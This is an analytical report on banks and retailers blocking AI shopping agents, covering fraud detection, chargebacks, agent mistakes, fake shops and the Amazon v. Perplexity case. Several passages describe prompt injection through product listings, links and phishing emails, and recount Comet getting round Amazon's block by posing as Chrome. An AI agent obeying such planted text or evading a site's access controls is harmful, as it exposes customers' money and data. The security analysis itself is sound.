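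In November JPMorgan went further and stopped agents from shopping with credit card details that its customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A card number does not give access to a bank account, so the concern must be about payments. The measure also affects retailers, because the bank may refuse the card after an agent has got through a shop's checkout.

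The broker Charles Schwab also cited security. Bank of America told customers to stop sharing their banking passwords with agents (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar restrictions at other large banks and the questions they raise about credentials, permissions and financial data. Yet some of the banks that block agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to access accounts, according to *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026). Those banks seem to object more to agents using customers' passwords than to the agents themselves.

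### May customers lend an agent their own access?

The natural reply is that the account belongs to the customer, who may let somebody else use it. People have long given a spouse or an assistant the password to a shop account, and few retailers try to stop them. Meta similarly counts Muse's browsing as the user's own activity. Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, observes that Meta says so only in its engineering post, which most users will not have read.

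The reply is most convincing on privacy. A purchase history is mostly information about the customer, who can print it out and show it to anyone. A retailer that stops the customer from sharing it with an agent, to protect the customer's privacy, needs a better reason than that the customer chose badly. The account also holds some information about other people, such as the addresses of friends who received presents, but the customer could share that without an agent too.

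An agent signed in to a customer's account can do far more than the customer asked for. A customer who asks for wipers has agreed to let the agent look for wipers and perhaps buy them. If instructions hidden in a product description make the agent send a television to a stranger, the customer never consented to that. A human assistant with the customer's password could also abuse it, but would be unlikely to obey such instructions. An assistant also works for only one household, whereas a flaw in a popular agent may affect all of its users at once.

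Consent also matters less if somebody else bears the loss. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank has told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. Beliūnas argues that under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, a customer who has shared a password may also have to bear the loss. A bank that can pass on the loss has less need to block agents for its own protection, but its customers have more reason to be careful.

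A wrong order is easier to undo than a bank transfer, which gives banks a further reason to refuse agent sign-ins. A shop can often cancel the order before it ships, and the customer may be able to return the goods, but money sent from a bank account may be gone within minutes.

Most of the dangers described here begin when an agent signs in. They give retailers a reason to keep agents out of accounts, or to ask the customer for confirmation before an order goes to a new address. They are a poor reason to stop agents from reading public product pages, which anyone can open without an account. Amazon's block of Muse apparently covered those pages too.

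## Do automated ordering and scraping make fraud harder to stop?

An agent that never misuses a customer's account can still cause trouble for a retailer, because many fraud defences treat automation itself as a warning sign. That worked well enough for years, since software that filled a basket and paid for it usually belonged to a thief or a reseller. Now honest customers have such software too, and a retailer that wants their orders needs another way to tell them from criminals.

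### What the bot defences are for

Much retail fraud involves repeating a simple action thousands of times. In credential stuffing, a program takes usernames and passwords stolen from one company and tries them on another company's login page. Most fail, but people reuse passwords, so a few open an account with a saved card. American Banker's *Bots and gift card theft drive holiday fraud surge* cites data from the bot-defence firm Arkose Labs pointing to a rise of at least 47% in such takeovers during the peak season. Thieves have good reason to prefer that season because, according to SOCRadar's *Holiday Shopping Cyber Threats 2025* (2025), holiday accounts tend to hold several saved cards, a loyalty balance and a current address, and hurried customers are more likely to ignore security prompts.

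Thieves use card testing to find out which stolen card numbers the banks haven't cancelled. A program tries a small purchase with each card, and the thief then places larger orders with the cards that work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Report Shows a Fundamental Shift in Ecommerce Fraud* (2026) puts the increase at 175% for card-testing attacks and 78% for account takeover attacks. It appeared in August, a month before Meta launched Muse, so Muse cannot explain either increase.

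Buying up scarce goods need not involve theft. American Banker explains that bots can complete a checkout faster than a person, which lets a reseller buy most of a limited edition or a discounted line and sell it at a higher price. The retailer gets paid in full, but other customers find the item sold out and may well blame the retailer.

Scrapers usually buy nothing, so they cause different problems. But shops often use the same software to detect all four activities, and it checks for speed, repetition and signs that no person is present.

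### Why an honest agent looks like a bot

Signifyd, which sells fraud protection, observes that shopping agents choose a product and check out in seconds, without the mouse movement, hesitation and familiar route through the shop that fraud systems learned from human customers. An agent sent to buy windscreen wipers, for example, has no reason to look at the sale on floor mats. Signifyd's description probably fits agreed checkout connections better than the slower agents that click through a shop's pages, but even those agents leave few of the usual traces of a person.

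Muse can also look fraudulent because of where it runs. ASIS, an association of security professionals, advises companies looking for fraudsters who use AI agents to check for signs of virtual machines and proxy networks. Muse runs on a virtual machine, so it would match one of those signs on every visit. A retailer that relied on that sign alone would refuse every Muse user, but ASIS recommends combining several kinds of evidence.

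A large agent can also look like one very busy visitor. Shops commonly limit how many sign-ins or payments they accept from one network address, because a thief trying 10,000 stolen passwords may send many of them from the same address. Agents similarly concentrate many customers' visits. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at the sites HUMAN Security protects, Muse sent 59% of agent requests in October, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. If a thousand people ask Muse to check on their orders and Meta's cloud uses only a few addresses, the shop sees those few addresses signing in to a thousand accounts.

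Some developers make it harder to tell legitimate agents from attackers. Arkose Labs examined sessions from July to September 2026 and rated 96.8% of those from the shopping agent Instinct as medium or high risk because Instinct used techniques that attackers also use, but it linked none of those sessions to an attack. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, adds that 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose considered legitimate carried no verified identity, and that Muse appears to a site as an ordinary Chrome browser. A shop that blocked Instinct on this evidence would turn away honest customers, but Instinct's developer would bear much of the blame.

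Criminals can also pretend to be agents. The bot-detection company DataDome sent requests to 698,214 websites under the faked name of an AI assistant, and nearly 80% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged them, Enterprise Security Tech reports. A shop that admits any visitor calling itself ChatGPT therefore makes it easy for thieves to get in under that name. This is perhaps the best version of the retailers' argument, because it holds even if every real agent is honest. A shop has to loosen its bot rules to let agents in, and the looser rules also help anyone who can imitate one.

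### What Black Friday changes

*Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) gives figures from the payments company Spreedly for the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday in 2025. Payment attempts rose 20% above a typical November day and refusals for suspected fraud rose 31%, so refusals per attempt went up by about 9%. Some of the extra refusals may have blocked honest shoppers who were spending more than usual or sending presents to new addresses. HUMAN Security found that AI agents' traffic to shops also rose that weekend, to 144.7% above the previous five days.

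A human reviewer can often tell whether an order is genuine, but few shops have enough reviewers in late November. The gift-card exchange Raise used to send as many as 18% of its orders to manual review, according to PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026). Gift cards attract thieves because they are nearly cash, so most shops would review a smaller share. At 18%, a shop with a million orders would have 180,000 to review, which would take 15,000 hours at five minutes each. Raise has since cut the share to 0.25% by using models from the fraud-prevention company Sardine, while its chargebacks fell from 0.53% to 0.29%. This suggests that software can replace most manual review without letting in more fraud, at least once somebody has trained it on the right kind of order.

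When stock is limited, a retailer has little time to check orders for fraud. If a shop holds an order for a games console until Monday, the customer may lose both the console and the discount. If it accepts fifty orders from a reseller and discovers the pattern on Monday, the consoles may already have shipped. Rejecting a good order is also costly when every competitor has a sale on. PYMNTS's *AI Helps Merchants Stop Holiday Fraud Without Losing Good Customers* (2026) points out that the retailer wastes what it spent to attract the customer and sends the demand elsewhere.

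### A worked example

The following calculation, whose assumptions are all illustrative, shows how honest agents make automation a weaker sign of fraud. Suppose a shop receives 1,000,000 orders over the holiday, of which 1,000 are automated and abusive. If nobody else uses automation, the shop can refuse every automated order without rejecting a legitimate one.

Now suppose that honest customers' agents place 4,000 of the other orders, or 0.4% of the total, which matches the share of worldwide transactions that ifeng attributes to agents. The shop's software still detects automation perfectly, but it now flags 5,000 orders, and only 1,000 of them, or 20%, are abusive. A flag is now weaker evidence of abuse because honest customers use automation too.

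The result depends heavily on how many honest agents there are. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts agents at about one order in 6,150, or only about 163 in a million.

| Honest agent orders in 1,000,000 | Orders flagged as automated | Share of flagged orders that are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 163 | 1,163 | 86% |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 20% |
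| 10,000 | 11,000 | 9% |

At Manic's rate, an "automated" flag would still have been right most of the time on Black Friday 2026 if the shop had 1,000 abusive orders, but only 38% of the time if it had 100. A retailer therefore needs to know both its own rate and its number of abusive orders to judge how reliable the flag is.

Of the 5,000 flagged orders in the main example, 4,000 come from good customers and 1,000 are abusive. Refusing the good orders and accepting the abusive ones can cost the shop different amounts. Suppose every order is worth $200, of which $20 is profit and $180 is the cost of the goods, and the abuse is theft for which the shop bears the loss. Refusing all the flagged orders would cost $80,000 in lost profit, while accepting them all would cost $180,000 in lost goods.

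So a shop with thin margins may sensibly refuse agent orders even when four in five are honest. On these assumptions, refusal stays cheaper until honest agent orders reach 9,000. The calculation ignores customers who never come back, which makes blocking look cheaper than it is. It also ignores the fact that some refused customers will place the order by hand, at no cost to the shop, which makes blocking look more expensive. The calculation doesn't apply to resellers, because they pay for what they take.

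The shop can do much better by adding a second check. Suppose this check flags 90% of the abusive orders and 5% of the honest ones. The shop then refuses 900 abusive orders and 200 honest ones, so 82% of its refusals are correct. It loses $4,000 in profit on the honest orders it refuses and $18,000 in goods to the abusive orders it misses. That total of $22,000 compares with the $80,000 it would lose by refusing every agent.

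ASIS lists several such signals: identical actions at the same moment, purchases that ignore the price, and many attempts with few successes. A card tester has trouble hiding the last of these, because testing means trying many cards to find out which ones fail. An agent buying wipers normally tries one card and sends the parcel to an address the customer has used before. One measure in RH-ISAC's *Familiar Fraud Tactics Expected to Arrive Through AI-Driven Traffic This Holiday Season* (2026) is a limit on how often a visitor may add cards or attempt payments. RH-ISAC is a body through which retailers and hospitality companies share information about threats. Such a limit catches repeated attempts by a person, an agent or an older kind of bot, but a shop has to count attempts by account or card as well as by IP address to avoid restricting everyone who uses Muse.

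A thief who already has a working card is harder to catch than one who is testing stolen cards. Signifyd warns that fraudulent agent orders can look "too clean", with no retries or failed payments. *Agentic AI*, by Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, explains that device details and browsing patterns disappear or become misleading when an agent buys, and that a merchant might have to judge an order from little more than a delivery address and a phone number. A check may therefore be able to catch 90% of card testing but not 90% of the fraud by patient thieves who each make one purchase.

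### How fast agent traffic grew

CHEQ, a cybersecurity company, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days after the release of Instinct and Muse, but agents still made up only a small fraction of traffic (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). For example, if agents made one visit in 100,000 before the increase, they would make about one in 1,000 after it.

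In June, CHEQ (2026) also launched Agent Intent, a product that assesses every visitor for its clients, so the company benefits when retailers worry about unknown agents. In an earlier report on its customers' traffic, CHEQ described its findings as "directional patterns". It is sensible to read the hundredfold figure the same way. Agent traffic rose very quickly, but the exact multiple may not apply to other groups of sites.

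Other counts of agent traffic also show growth, but by smaller multiples. Rijo reports that agent traffic at HUMAN Security's clients in October was about eight times its August level. Arkose Labs saw Muse's sessions rise more than thirtyfold in September, while other agents' sessions stayed roughly flat. Orders grew too. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, again from a very low base.

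How fast agent orders grew may have mattered more to the fraud argument than how many there were. A model learns to tell legitimate orders from fraudulent ones using past orders with known outcomes, and few of the autumn's agent orders were old enough to have one.

### Are agents' orders more fraudulent?

There seems to be no public figure for 2026 comparing the fraud rates of agent-placed and human orders. Forter's holiday count covers the number, value and checkout method of agent orders, but not their fraud rate. Retailers may have their own figures, but those that blocked agents have not cited any.

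The closest evidence comes from Arkose Labs and mildly favours agents. Arkose classified 77.4% of AI agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots, and linked no Muse or Instinct session to an attack, as Lagonsin reports. But it counted sessions rather than orders, and its traffic came from banking, gaming, technology and travel sites. Its data also ended in September, when Muse was three weeks old. The other 22.6% of agent sessions can't be used as a fraud rate for shops, because Arkose includes malicious agents among AI agents and many sessions never involve a purchase.

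The figures that make AI look dangerous mostly measure traffic referred by chatbots, not orders placed by agents. Riskified found that this traffic was 2.3 times as risky as traffic from Google search at one large ticket seller and 1.8 times as risky at one electronics merchant. Riskified chose both merchants as examples of industries where the risk was higher. Ynetnews' *Stopping fraud in the age of AI shopping agents* is more relevant because it reports that Riskified had detected signs of resellers using AI agents to buy stock. If so, some agent orders were abusive in the way retailers feared, though Ynetnews gives no count.

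General fraud statistics do not settle the question either. Before the 2025 season, Forter reported that automated fraud attempts against the businesses it serves had risen 202% in a year (eCommerceNews, 2025). That figure includes attacks by all kinds of software, most of which would have existed without shopping agents. The payment processor Adyen found that payments crime had declined overall but warned that the threat was moving towards AI and misuse by consumers (Adams, 2026, *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*).

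Forecasts are more pessimistic than the measurements. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* expects merchants and financial institutions to have higher fraud losses until controls on agent purchases mature. Mastercard's summary of that report describes agent shopping as still in a pilot phase for many banks and merchants, which helps explain why there was so little to measure.

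RH-ISAC made a more careful assessment four days before Black Friday. It had "moderate confidence" that most of the season's risk from agent shopping would come from familiar crimes, such as card testing and account takeover, committed through AI-driven traffic. This is a judgement by analysts and doesn't include a fraud rate, but RH-ISAC represents the possible victims. It also asked companies to share what they saw of agent-driven fraud, presumably because it had too few cases to work with. If the assessment is right, the main problem for retailers is that thieves become harder to pick out among honest agents, which can happen even if agents' orders are no more fraudulent than anyone else's.

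### What scraping costs a retailer

According to Rijo, only 1.9% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security saw in October reached checkout, where payment fraud could occur. An agent comparing forty sets of wipers sends requests that resemble scraping on a very small scale. Only some of retailers' objections to such visits concern security.

| Effect of automated copying | Kind of harm |
|---|---|
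| The site slows down or fails, so customers cannot use it | Security |
| The retailer pays for more servers | Commercial |
| A competitor copies prices and stock levels | Commercial |
| Another site copies reviews, photographs or designs | Commercial, unless a criminal uses them to build an imitation shop |
| Visitor and advertising counts become unreliable | Mainly commercial |

Of these problems, server load is the one that could become an emergency on Black Friday. Servers do more work to produce a search page than to send a stored photograph, and too many requests can keep real customers out, just as a deliberate attack would. A retailer can limit how many pages each visitor may request, which would stop a program from copying the whole catalogue without affecting the wiper agent. Amazon does not mention an overloaded site in any of its quoted complaints about Muse.

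Copying can hurt a small retailer badly without endangering any customer. In *As AI shopping agents proliferate, both retailers and consumers have concerns* (Parisi, 2026), Upasna Singh, founder of the online fashion boutique U-Glam, says she regularly deals with bots that scrape designs she has spent months perfecting or try to reach payments and customer data. The attempts to reach customer data are a security threat, but the designs were already public on her website, so copying them is a commercial loss and possibly a copyright problem.

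Automated visits also make it harder to tell what customers want. If agents open a product page 10,000 times, the retailer may order more of something that few people would have looked at. Parisi writes that retailers have to spend more time separating agents from people in their traffic. PPC Land, a marketing news site, adds that session counts and bounce rates (the share of visitors who leave after one page) become less meaningful. A shop that pays for advertising by the click may also pay for clicks that no person made. This is separate from the advertising income that a retailer such as Amazon loses when agents ignore the adverts on its own pages. There is also a small security risk, since fraud software trained on visitor data may make mistakes if agents in that data were labelled as people.

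But visitor counts were unreliable long before Muse. SOCRadar cites an estimate by CHEQ that 35.7% of Black Friday "shoppers" are bots or fake users. CHEQ sells protection against them, so its estimate may be high, but even if the true share were a third of that, honest agents would add little to it.

Retailers' rules sometimes cover both scraping and automated buying. MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents* quotes a rule Shopify added to its merchants' sites that prohibits both "automated scraping" and "buy-for-me" agents. The two call for different measures. Scrapers never need to check out, so they can still copy a shop's prices if it only blocks agents at payment. Banning known agents from browsing does little more, because a determined scraper will not identify itself.

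## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

A customer who sends an agent to buy windscreen wipers may end up with an unwanted charge. The agent may choose wipers that don't fit the car, it may pay an imitation shop that never sends any, or a thief may hijack it and order a television. A different party bears the loss in each case, although people often call all three fraud. Who bears the loss affects whether a retailer has reason to block agents.

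### How a chargeback works

A customer disputes a card payment with the bank or card company that issued the card. If the claim looks valid, the issuer credits the customer and sends the dispute through the card network to the bank that handles the retailer's payments. That bank takes the money back from the retailer and usually charges a fee. The retailer can accept the loss or send evidence, such as proof of delivery or a record that the customer signed in before ordering. If the retailer and the issuer still disagree, the network can decide between them.

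Who pays depends on why the customer disputes the charge. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* explains that US rules let cardholders challenge unauthorised charges and certain billing errors. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, a charge is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Billing errors include charges for goods that never arrive or that differ from what the seller agreed to deliver. The customer has 60 days from the card statement to report a billing error, so disputes over Black Friday orders can arrive until about February 2027.

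The table shows where the loss usually falls when the customer paid with a US credit card.

| What happened | Customer | Genuine retailer | Card issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief placed the order | $50 at most, usually nothing | Usually the goods and a fee | The payment, if it verified the buyer at checkout |
| The agent bought something unsuitable | Usually the full price | The cost of a return, if it accepts one | Nothing, unless it has promised cover |
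| The agent paid a fake shop | Usually nothing, after a dispute | Nothing | The payment, if it cannot recover it from the fake shop's bank |

Retailers usually pay for a thief's order because they have shipped the goods and cannot prove that the cardholder was the buyer. This applies to any stolen card or account, whether or not the thief used an agent.

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer has usually authorised it to buy, and the shop has sent what the agent ordered. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares this to lending somebody a credit card. If they choose badly, the bank still considers the purchase authorised. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks, calls this "the new refund trap". KSL reports that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks have also warned that customers may have to pay for such purchases.

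The agent's developer does not appear in the table because the customer paid the shop, not Meta or OpenAI. Anyone who wants the developer to pay has to make a separate claim against it, and a retailer that never agreed to let the agent in may have no contract on which to base one. Retailers have a fair complaint that the developer is best placed to correct the agent but loses nothing directly when the agent orders the wrong wipers.

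Prompt injection makes it harder to say whether a purchase was authorised. Suppose the hidden line in the wiper listing had added a $300 tool kit instead of an air freshener. The customer never wanted the tool kit but did give the agent access to the card. The customer could argue that the agent had no authority to buy it, and the shop could argue that the agent appeared to have that authority. If the issuer accepts the customer's argument, an honest retailer may have to cover the loss from an attack on somebody else's software.

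### How often agents choose badly

Visa (2026) tested 22 agents to measure how often they make mistakes. The models came from 12 developers, and each model attempted 15 shopping tasks three times, for a total of 990 runs. The customer in each task revealed only some of what they wanted. One customer, shopping for a television, mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended and a membership with a supplier, but the model had to ask about the budget, games and the video format of the family's recordings. If no product met the requirements, the model was supposed to buy nothing.

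The models failed in 42.8% of the 990 runs. In 54% of those failures, or about 23% of all runs (roughly 229), they still chose a product. In the remaining failures, about 20% of all runs, they bought nothing, which could waste a customer's time but not their money. Some successful runs also ended without a purchase because nothing suitable was available, so at least 28% of the purchases the models chose came from failed runs.

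The 23% is an upper limit on unsuitable purchases in the test, because a model could fail even if it chose a suitable product. To rule out lucky guesses, Visa required a model to discover every requirement as well as make the right decision. A model that picked a suitable television without asking about the budget failed, and its choice counted as a purchase in a failed run. Visa does not say how many of the 229 choices were suitable in this way. Its announcement also gives no pass rate for people, who make unsuitable purchases too.

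A week later, Visa's announcement in Taiwan gave slightly different results. 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, reports that 43.4% of runs failed and 53% of those failures ended in a purchase. The two sets of results differ by about six failed runs, but in both, 23% of all runs failed and ended in a purchase.

The test ended before checkout and payment, which Visa plans to add, so it could not measure how many bad choices a customer would have caught before paying. Asking the customer to approve a purchase helps less when the mistake is hard to see, because someone who doesn't know which wipers fit the car may well approve the wrong ones.

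The best model passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst 28.9%. The five models that discovered most about the customer's needs averaged 70.2%, compared with 44.4% for the five that discovered least. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that Gemini and Muse scored highest. Amazon had blocked one of the better performers more than six weeks before the results came out. A retailer concerned about mistaken orders would have more reason to refuse the lowest-scoring agents.

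Even a good model was unreliable. Averaged across models and tasks, agents succeeded on all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time, so one successful purchase did not guarantee another. Visa has a commercial interest in publicizing this because it sells services meant to make agent purchases more trustworthy, but it has also said that the results do not mean agents are unready for commerce.

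### Fake shops

CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), published the day before Black Friday, warned that scammers were using AI to copy real online stores and that shopping agents often could not tell the difference. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that by 15 November the data company Spokeo had found 65 fake stores imitating 60 brands, including Converse and L.L. Bean. The fake stores copied logos, photographs and product descriptions, and a scammer could build one in hours.

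Spokeo's count shows that fake shops exist, but not that agents use them. The evidence on AI comes from Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands, whether those brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site. Podqi counted as risky any shop that impersonated a brand, any seller of suspected counterfeits and any abandoned web address, which a scammer could take over.

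*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Podqi found risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The chatbots recommended the risky site in 57% of these answers, mentioned it without comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. In one, Perplexity described an unrelated address as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and the best place to find guaranteed authentic items.

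Focal News, citing Podqi, reports that more than 18% of answers "drew on" a fake, infringing or invalid website. That is about twice the 9% figure, perhaps because it includes sites that a chatbot consulted but did not show to the user. The 9% is easier to interpret because it comes with the number of answers and a breakdown by service. However, it does not show the drop that Antipov reports, from 12% to 7% between two rounds of questions in the same month.

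Podqi tested chatbots with prepared questions, and none of them bought anything, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would hand over a card number. An agent might detect a strange address or a missing returns policy when it opened the page. It might also go straight to checkout, whereas a person would have had another chance to become suspicious. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test that came closer to a purchase. Across 6,156 shopping runs, nine models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, but Claude Opus never did, so the weakness seems to depend heavily on the model.

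Shoppers have lost money after following a chatbot's advice. Android Authority describes some who ordered from copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer that went into administration in January 2026. They also gave the scammers their payment details. A single-use card number, such as those Stripe's Link issues to Muse, would limit further losses because the scammers could not reuse it.

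Scams on fake shops don't give a genuine retailer a reason to block agents, because its block works only on its own site. Blocking may even increase the risk, since an agent that can't open the real shop has to look elsewhere, and a fake shop won't block it. When Muse had trouble with eBay, it sent some users to mirror sites, though The Verge did not report that those sites were fraudulent.

Fake shops still harm the brands they imitate, whose staff may have to deal with angry customers. Thieves may also use card details stolen through a fake shop to buy from a genuine one later. But the customer would have lost those details whether or not the genuine shop allowed agents.

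### What the retailers' terms and card companies promise

Best Buy disclaims responsibility for errors by digital agents in its terms, ifeng reports. Target warned customers that purchases made by Gemini would be "considered transactions authorized by you". Parisi explains that the customer would have to pay even if Gemini made the wrong decision.

Many chargebacks depend on whether the customer authorised the purchase, which Target's wording covers. The card issuer is not bound by Target's terms because it never agreed to them, but Target can submit them as evidence in a dispute. They are less useful if a thief has taken over the customer's agent, because a shop's terms cannot remove the cardholder's legal protection against unauthorised charges. The retailer may still have to bear that loss.

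American Express, by contrast, has offered to protect customers against some mistakes. On 12 November, Kiplinger wrote that it was the only credit card provider then protecting customers against incorrect AI purchases. More than two weeks later, ifeng wrote that American Express planned to cover wrong charges on eligible transactions by registered agents. The accounts differ on whether the cover had begun.

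The condition about registered agents matters more. A customer who types an American Express number into an unregistered agent would presumably not be covered if the agent chose badly. If American Express pays the claims itself, retailers benefit too, because a customer with the wrong television can get the money back without the shop facing a chargeback.

Stripe's Link wallet requires customers to approve Muse's purchases, which protects careful customers but also creates a record that could count against them in a dispute. OpenAI's Wallet and Visa's systems for agents offer spending limits. A $50 limit prevents an agent from buying a $500 television, but unless it covers all purchases together, it doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong wipers ten times.

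Most consumers would rather approve each purchase, according to an Ipsos report that Parisi cites. In a Visa survey, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. Their caution makes sense while customers remain responsible for most of an agent's mistakes.

### Do mistaken orders still justify a block?

If a retailer can make customers responsible for their agents' mistakes, it has less need to refuse the agents. Target has chosen to sell through Gemini on those terms. Amazon also accepts some automated buying. In a test by KSL, Amazon's own AI tool could watch a product's price and buy the product when the price fell low enough. Amazon has more control over its own tool than over Muse, but it evidently does not think a person has to be present for every order.

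Retailers can reply that terms don't eliminate the cost of a mistake. A customer may return the wipers under the ordinary returns policy without mentioning the agent, and the shop then pays to process the return and perhaps for postage. It also pays staff to answer complaints. If it insists that the mistake was the customer's fault, it may lose that customer's business.

Burkan Bur, who runs the search marketing team at the agency The Ad Firm, told Parisi that shopping agents often read stored copies of pages that are hours old, while some prices change 40 to 60 times a day. When the price is wrong or the product has sold out, he said, customers blame the retailer rather than the agent. This problem mainly affects recommendations, because an agent that opens the shop's own checkout, as Muse does, should see the current price before asking the customer to approve it.

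A rough calculation suggests that ordinary returns alone would seldom justify a block. In the earlier example, the shop makes $20 profit on a $200 order. Suppose customers return 23% of agents' orders, using Visa's figure as a pessimistic guess, and each return costs the shop $15, with the goods resold at full price. On 100 orders, the shop would make $1,540 from the 77 that customers keep and lose $345 on the 23 they return, leaving $1,195. It would lose money overall only if each return cost more than about $67.

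That could happen with electronics, because a shop may have to sell an opened laptop at a large discount. It is much less likely with unopened wipers. A retailer of expensive goods could therefore have a good reason to ask for confirmation before an agent buys, or to refuse agent orders for certain products. That reason would not apply to browsing, which creates no returns.

Disputes over who placed an order are a more serious problem for retailers than returns. A customer who regrets a purchase may tell the card issuer that a thief made it. Another may dispute an order because they don't recognise it, when their own agent placed it weeks earlier. The retailer then has to show that the agent was acting for the customer, which is hard if the agent never identified itself.

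## What did the courts make of Amazon's security argument?

Amazon has tested its case against outside shopping agents in a lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser. It won an order in March 2026, but the order never took effect, and an appeals court threw it out in August. The judges focused on whose permission an agent needs and who was using Amazon's computers, and said much less about whether Comet was dangerous.

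### How Amazon came to sue

The dispute began before Comet existed. Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, gives Amazon's version. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could make returns hard for customers. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents off Amazon until the two companies agreed on terms.

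Comet signs in to the customer's own account. Amazon noticed Comet in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon restricted Comet's access. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got around the restriction. Comet sent the same identifying text as Google Chrome, according to the complaint, PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports.

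Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 in the federal district court for Northern California. In its complaint, it accused Perplexity of disguising an automated browser "as a human user" to enter private accounts (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025). The same day, it asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would keep Comet out during the case. In deciding whether to grant one, a judge considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, which side an order would hurt more, and what the public interest requires.

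### The harms Amazon alleged

The letter and the complaint combine risks to customers with costs to Amazon.

| Alleged harm | What Amazon relied on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals could hijack Comet and steal customers' data | Press reports of attacks that researchers had demonstrated | Risk to accounts and data |
| Perplexity could collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories | Perplexity's own terms, which also disclaim responsibility for data security | Risk to accounts and data |
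| Amazon could not manage these risks while Comet posed as Chrome | The identifying text Comet sent | Risk to accounts and data; loss of control |
| Staff had to trace Comet, restrict it and then start again | Amazon's account of the work | Investigation cost |
| Customers might miss the best price or delivery option | Comet did not offer to add items to an existing delivery | Commercial |

Kaba's letter does not mention advertising. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* covers the later proceedings, where the burden on Amazon's advertising system came up. That burden is a commercial harm that Amazon could suffer even if Comet were perfectly secure.

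The evidence for the first risk was real but indirect. Kaba cited a report on "CometJacking", in which one click on a malicious link made Comet's assistant steal data, and another on security audits by the browser maker Brave and the security firm Guardio. In those audits, Comet read an obvious phishing email, opened the linked site and asked the user for their bank login. Kaba named no Amazon customer who had lost data or money this way, and wrote only that Perplexity "appears to be" putting customers' data at risk.

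*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, accepts that prompt injection could make Comet buy goods on Amazon and send them to an attacker. Its author is a former Mozilla employee who openly favours users' control over sites' control. The post argues that this risk is no worse than a serious flaw in an ordinary browser, and asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that are slow to fix such flaws. The comparison is fair for the damage one attack can do, but it works less well for how often attacks might happen. As the post concedes, a good browser exploit is too valuable to use for stealing an iPad, while a planted sentence might be cheap enough. Developers can also patch most browser flaws, but nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection.

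The post also expresses scepticism about the disguise. Chrome's own identifying text contains the names of other browsers, because sites often turn away software they don't recognise. This explains why a new browser would copy Chrome, but not why Perplexity would keep doing so after Amazon asked it to stop.

### How Perplexity replied

Perplexity mainly argued that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users, not by the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Parameter reports that its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said sites should treat a user's agent like the user, and that the company claims login details stay on the user's device. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon responded in December 2025 that even if Comet's requests passed through the user's computer, the agent on Perplexity's system did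 the sending and receiving.

Amazon's complaint that Comet transmitted sensitive data, mentioned in Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), is compatible with Perplexity's claim about logins. In its opinion, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the appeals court explained that Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. The password could therefore stay on the customer's laptop while a picture of their order history went to Perplexity.

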